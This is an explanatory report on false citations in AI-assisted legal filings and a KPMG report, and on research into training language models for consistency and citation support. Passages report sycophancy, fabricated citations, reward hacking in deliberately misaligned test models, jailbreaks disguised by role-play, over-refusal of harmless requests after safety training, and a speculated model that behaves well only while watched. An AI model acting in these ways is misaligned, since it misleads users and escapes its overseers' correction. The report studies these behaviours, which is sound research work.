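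The lawyer said that *Twigg* came from a Reddit article her client had shown her, and that she had assumed the lower court had checked it. The article didn't contain the additional details. At the hearing, she said she couldn't remember where she had found them and conceded that AI tools might have supplied them. The court fined her $5,000.

The ruling establishes that *Twigg* is fictitious, but not that a language model invented it, since nobody traced the source of the Reddit article. The invented reference had also gained authority by the time of the appeal, because the lawyer could point to a signed court order that cited it.

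Court cases alone can't show how common false citations are. The UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* mentions more than 220 US federal cases in the first quarter of 2026, but calculating a rate would also require the number of filings that lawyers prepared with AI and the number of false citations that no one noticed.

### KPMG's report on AI

In October 2025, the consulting firm KPMG published a report on how businesses use AI agents. GPTZero, which makes software to detect AI-written text and false citations, found it through an automated search for suspicious reports. According to GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations*, published in June 2026, only five of the report's 45 references pointed accurately to real sources. Another 28 were garbled versions of real sources, usually with the wrong title, and the remaining 12 were too vague to trace. Few, if any, of the references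 were therefore entirely invented, as *Twigg* was.

GPTZero also judged whether the sources supported the report's claims, and these verdicts match poorly with its verdicts on whether the references were accurate. Only one of the five accurate references fully supported its claim, compared with 11 of the 28 garbled ones. The report cited one garbled reference as evidence that a railway company uses AI agents, but the reference led to a 2019 press release from the company that doesn't mention AI.

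GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such errors, but the *Financial Times* checked the findings with the organisations concerned. The bank UBS called the claims about it "factually incorrect" and Swiss Federal Railways called those about its service "not accurate", according to *KPMG report contained AI hallucinations on benefits of . . . AI*, Swissinfo's reprint of the newspaper's article. KPMG said it took accuracy seriously, expected its staff to verify sources and had removed the report from websites while it investigated.

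GPTZero infers from the pattern of errors that an AI research tool was used, since a person would be unlikely to paraphrase nearly every title. The inference is reasonable, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists both the system and the extent of its involvement as unconfirmed.

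## What happens when consistency or citation support is trained or checked

A successful repair can show what caused a fault. For example, replies at temperature zero became identical when the server always added numbers in the same order, which showed that rounding had caused the variation. Likewise, if a model contradicts itself less after training that adds no new facts, missing knowledge can't have been the only cause of the contradictions. The inference is weaker when a repair could have worked in several ways, as is true of most training.

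### A penalty for answers that clash

Ordinary training scores each answer separately. In supervised training, the model scores better by giving the reference answer a higher probability, and in reinforcement learning, it gets a reward for each answer it generates. Neither score changes if the answer contradicts the model's answer to another question.

Pres and colleagues propose adding a function φ that looks at several related questions together with the model's answers. It is 0 if the answers are consistent and −1 if they are not. In one version of the proposal, training maximises

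L(θ) + λ E[φ(x₁, …, xₙ, y₁, …, yₙ)].

θ is the model's parameters, L is the ordinary score, the x's are the questions, and the y's are the sampled answers. E is the average over samples, and the weight λ determines how much of the ordinary score can be traded for consistency.

In their example, a model learns the false statement that Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan. It should then answer "False" to a contradictory statement, such as "The Meiji era fell in Japan's feudal period." Suppose it answers "True" to the first statement with a probability of 95% and to the second with 60%. If it answers them separately, it says "True" to both 57% of the time, so the average of φ is −0.57. Lowering the second probability to 5% raises the average to about −0.05. Lowering the first to 5% instead would raise it to −0.03, so φ alone would also reward the model for forgetting the new fact. The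 ordinary score L prevents this by penalising the model for rejecting what it was taught.

This calculation counts only answering "True" to both statements as a failure. The published rule requires the two answers to differ, so it also penalises answering "False" to both. That is right for a statement and its negation, but too strict for "opened in 1931" and "opened in 1932", which are both false if the bridge opened in 1933.

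A developer can use φ as a reward in reinforcement learning, or sample many answers and train on the consistent sets. Pres and colleagues argue that this is practical because judging whether two answers agree is easier than writing consistent answers, so a language model can act as the judge. GPT-4o's poor results on the invented maps show that this isn't always true. Pres and colleagues also acknowledge that a model could satisfy φ with answers too cautious to contradict anything, which is another reason to keep L.

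### Why more text would not help

Dragonevskiy (2026) argues in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* that ordinary pretraining needs an extra term of this kind. Suppose two writers mention the Dunmarrow Bridge equally often. One says it opened in 1931 and usually writes like an archivist, while the other denies it and usually writes like a guidebook. If 70% of each writer's texts are in their usual style, an ideal model gives 1931 a probability of 70% after an archivist's opening and 30% after a guidebook's. A bettor could then buy a ticket on 1931 for 0.30 in the guidebook style and sell one for 0.70 in the archivist style, gaining 0.40 regardless of when the bridge opened. More text from the same writers would not remove this gap, because the model already matches their frequencies.

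Dragonevskiy accepts that a model should use style to predict documents, since style is evidence about the author. But a user's style is no evidence of when a bridge opened. On this account, the fault lies in what pretraining rewards. The proof doesn't cover post-training, so it doesn't show how much of the fault remains in a finished chatbot.

Dragonevskiy then penalised models during training for the profit that a bettor could guarantee by betting against them. Before this training, models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters lost up to 0.15 per unit staked on negations and changes of question format. The penalty reduced the losses on negations about a hundredfold, but half of the runs ended with uninformative probabilities, which can also avoid the penalty. Adding a calibration term prevented this without lowering accuracy. That term alone reduced the losses on negations by a factor of about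 2.4, so the improvement was not due entirely to the betting penalty. The 7-billion-parameter model also became almost completely certain about most statements, which Dragonevskiy considers partly a degenerate way of being coherent. The training did not reduce factual errors.

Andrews (2026) proposes a similar penalty in *Revealed Rationality*. He cites a 2025 experiment in which training a model on the outcomes of its forecasts made the forecasts more coherent, although the training did not target coherence. Some incoherence may therefore be a by-product of inaccuracy.

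### Training on a model's own conclusions

Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, had Llama-2-7B produce its own training data:

1. The model writes claims on various subjects.
2. For each claim, it writes statements that follow from it and statements that contradict it.
3. It estimates how probable each statement is, and software finds the most probable way to label them all true or false without a contradiction.
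4. The model trains on the labelled statements.

The third step can overturn the original claim. Suppose the model writes that the Dunmarrow Bridge opened in 1932, and gives this a probability of 60%. It gives 20% to a consequence of the claim, "The bridge was closed to traffic throughout 1931", and 80% to a contradictory statement, "Cars crossed the bridge in 1931". Accepting the claim means accepting the consequence and rejecting the contradictory statement, and this combination scores 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.024. The opposite combination scores 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.256, so the software labels the claim false.

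On a test of factual claims, accuracy rose from 71.7% with prompting alone to 83.5% after training the model on its own more probable claims and their consequences. The model received no outside facts, so some of its earlier errors did not come from missing knowledge. But training without the consequences gave 80.0%, and results varied by several points between runs. Much of the gain may have come from practice at the task.

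The researchers also used 250 pairs of similar statements, one true and one false, such as two about where the actress Zendaya grew up. The "both false" column below is calculated from their published figures.

| Training data | Called both true | Called both false | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompting only) | 34.4% | 18.4% | 36.8% |
| Own claims | 20.4% | 28.8% | 47.6% |
| Claims and contradictory statements | 12.0% | 36.8% | 47.6% |
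| Claims, consequences and contradictory statements | 19.2% | 27.6% | 49.6% |

After training, the model called both statements in a pair true far less often, but it called both false more often. Part of the apparent gain in consistency therefore comes from the model answering "false" more often. The increase in pairs with two correct answers is better evidence of improvement, and most of that increase came from training on the claims alone.

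Another of their experiments is more informative about the cause. After ordinary training on sentences such as "Jennifer Lawrence's mother is Karen Lawrence", the model answered only 2.2% of reversed questions correctly, such as who Karen Lawrence's child is. When it was also trained on consequences it had drawn from those sentences, it answered 48.3% correctly. The model could evidently draw the conclusion when the fact was in its prompt, but ordinary training on the fact did not store the conclusion. This supports the recall account, in which some wordings fail to retrieve what a model has learned. However, accuracy on questions in the original direction fell from 95.3% to 87.9%, and accuracy on reversed questions about people's descriptions reached only 10.7% or 15.7%, depending on the direction.

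Betz and Richardson's small models also became more consistent when trained on their own conclusions. But *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) reports that supervised training on consistent reasoning generalised poorly to new scenarios. Training examples were also hard to collect, because the models seldom produced consistent reasoning. The researchers instead used reinforcement learning with a consistency reward.

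### Ignoring a user's wrong suggestion

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, trained models to give the same answer whether or not the user suggests one. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. The researchers recorded a model's answer to a multiple-choice question, added a remark that the user preferred a wrong option, and trained the model to repeat its original answer. The table shows how often the models resisted wrong suggestions on new questions, and their accuracy on the same questions without suggestions.

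| Model | Resisted, before | Resisted, after | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 61.0% | 61.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 76.9% | 78.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 65.9% | 66.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 81.4% | 82.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 90.3% | 89.1% |

The models could already answer without the suggestion, so this training only had to stop the suggestion from interfering. An experiment without training supports this. Gemma 2 2B resisted 86% of the suggestions, up from 49%, when researchers replaced its activations on the question with those from the version without the suggestion.

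Training the activations to match those from the plain question worked about as well as training on answers, but it lowered Gemini's accuracy by 2.5 points rather than 1.2. Training on answers from GPT-3.5, an older model, was much worse and reduced Gemini's accuracy to 66.4%.

A model can also learn to ignore too much. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained Gemini to refuse dangerous requests disguised by role-play and similar tricks. On one test, the success rate of these requests fell from 67.8% to 2.9%, but Gemini also answered fewer harmless requests that looked similar, down from 98.1% to 73.1%. The sycophancy test used only wrong suggestions, so it doesn't show whether the trained models would also ignore a user who was right.

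### When consistency makes a fault permanent

Training a model to repeat its own answer doesn't correct that answer if it's wrong. If the bridge model usually answers 1932, it will learn to answer 1932 consistently. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proves that preferring jointly probable answers can, under certain conditions, give the best available lower bound on a model's worst-case accuracy, but this bound doesn't guarantee that any particular answer is correct.

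In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) trained models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to misbehave, then applied seven kinds of consistency training across 602 runs. The consistency training reduced the exploitation of flawed success measures in 63% of the relevant runs but reduced sycophancy in only 25%. In most of the other sycophancy runs, the models became more likely to confirm a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem.

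In Africa and Mani's experiments, the two methods from Irpan and colleagues raised sycophancy by 10.0 and 18.8 percentage points. Africa and Mani attribute the difference from Irpan's results to how the models behaved before training. Irpan's models usually answered well when the question contained no suggestion, whereas their own models were often already sycophantic on these plain questions, which supplied the training answers.

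The effect also depended on how a method chose its training answers. Sycophancy hardly changed (−0.7 points) when models trained on a single greedy answer to each question, but rose by 7.8 points when they first revised their answers and trained on the revisions. In Llama 3.1 models without post-training, consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points, while in the post-trained versions it fell by 0.2 points. These results are a reason to test a model again after consistency training, but they are weak evidence that such training would make an ordinary chatbot, which has had post-training, more sycophantic.

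Pres and colleagues discuss a more speculative risk. Strong pressure for consistency across many situations might lead a model to form a stable representation of itself, which could help it recognise tests and behave well only while someone is watching. They reply that a model trained to describe its own behaviour accurately should be easier to oversee.

### Keeping a real disagreement visible

Even if the majority answer is right, training towards it can hide a disagreement, just as greedy decoding does. The joint objective doesn't require hiding the disagreement. A model can satisfy φ by always mentioning both dates for the bridge if φ compares the full meaning of the answers, but comparing only the years may push the model to choose one. Pres and colleagues also suggest a version of φ that rewards calibrated probabilities.

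For questions of value, they instead propose that answers should agree for users who share principles but may differ between groups whose principles conflict. Andrews similarly recommends testing coherence within one assigned role rather than across roles. Neither exception should apply to the bridge's opening date, which is the same for every user. None of the experiments described here rewarded a model for reporting a dispute, so they don't show how well a model would learn to do so.

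### Inconsistent search and inconsistent writing

When a model answers from retrieved documents, two wordings of a question can get different answers because the search finds different documents or because the model treats the same documents differently. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) separates the two causes using Llama-3.1-8B. On six sets of questions, only 27% to 52% of the documents found for either of two paraphrases were found for both. Giving every paraphrase the same documents raised the consistency of the answers by 9 to 22 points, to between 68 and 89 on a 100-point scale. The remaining inconsistency came from how the model wrote its answers, so both search and writing contributed.

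The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for giving similar answers to different paraphrases of the same question. For questions with short answers, they also rewarded accuracy. This improved consistency and maintained or improved accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-3B. However, the reward measured shared wording, so a model could earn it by repeating stock phrases. The training also left the search unchanged.

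Averaging over paraphrases is an alternative that needs no training. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests both approaches on models that score how well a robot has followed an instruction. Averaging reduced contradictory scores but didn't eliminate them, and it required several queries per score. Training the models to vary less between paraphrases improved both consistency and accuracy, with no extra computation when the models are used.

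### Rewarding and checking citations

Researchers have used reinforcement learning to encourage citations since WebGPT, an OpenAI system from 2021. *EvidenceRL* (2026) argues that most such methods reward correct answers rather than agreement with the evidence. A model that gives the correct answer but cites an irrelevant source could still get the full reward. The paper proposes rewarding agreement with the evidence instead.

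That would address citation support but not necessarily faithfulness, since a model could still answer from memory and then find a page that agrees. Training on altered pages would make this harder, but it would also teach the model to repeat a page's mistakes.

Another option is to check citations before the user sees them. *CiteGuard* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2025) first tested whether GPT-4o could recognise the papers that scientists had cited for their claims. GPT-4o accepted no wrong citations, but it recognised only 16% to 17% of the correct ones when given the abstract and 36% to 38% when given the full text. A system that deleted every citation GPT-4o rejected would lose most of the correct ones. GPT-4o did better with the full text, which shows that part of the problem was missing context.

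CiteGuard searches for a paper that suits a claim, which one can then compare with the citation in question. It doesn't directly judge whether a page supports the claim. It can look up the text around the claim and search inside papers, whereas an earlier tool, CiteAgent, searched only titles and abstracts and often failed to open the full text. The test used 130 excerpts from computer science papers, each with one citation removed. With GPT-4o, CiteGuard found the original paper in 45.1% of cases, compared with 35.4% for CiteAgent. With DeepSeek-R1, CiteGuard reached 68.1%, close to the human score of 69.2%.

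This scoring is too strict, because another paper may support the claim equally well. When Choi and colleagues also accepted alternatives that human experts had approved, CiteGuard's score with GPT-4o rose to 62.9%.

CiteGuard's advantage over CiteAgent was much smaller on a second set of excerpts, which covered other sciences and included longer passages. CiteGuard scored 42.6% and CiteAgent 39.6%, both using Kimi-K2. In biomedicine, the scores were 28.3% and 26.6%, a difference of one correct answer in 60 attempts.

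It is unknown whether any of these gains would hold in live web search. The training with paraphrases used a fixed copy of Wikipedia, and CiteGuard searches Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers. The programs that repair broken web addresses work on the live web, but they check only that a page exists. A web assistant would also have to judge news reports, shops and forums. More thorough checking also takes more computation. When CiteGuard read whole papers instead of searching within them, its accuracy rose by three points, but it processed twice as many tokens.
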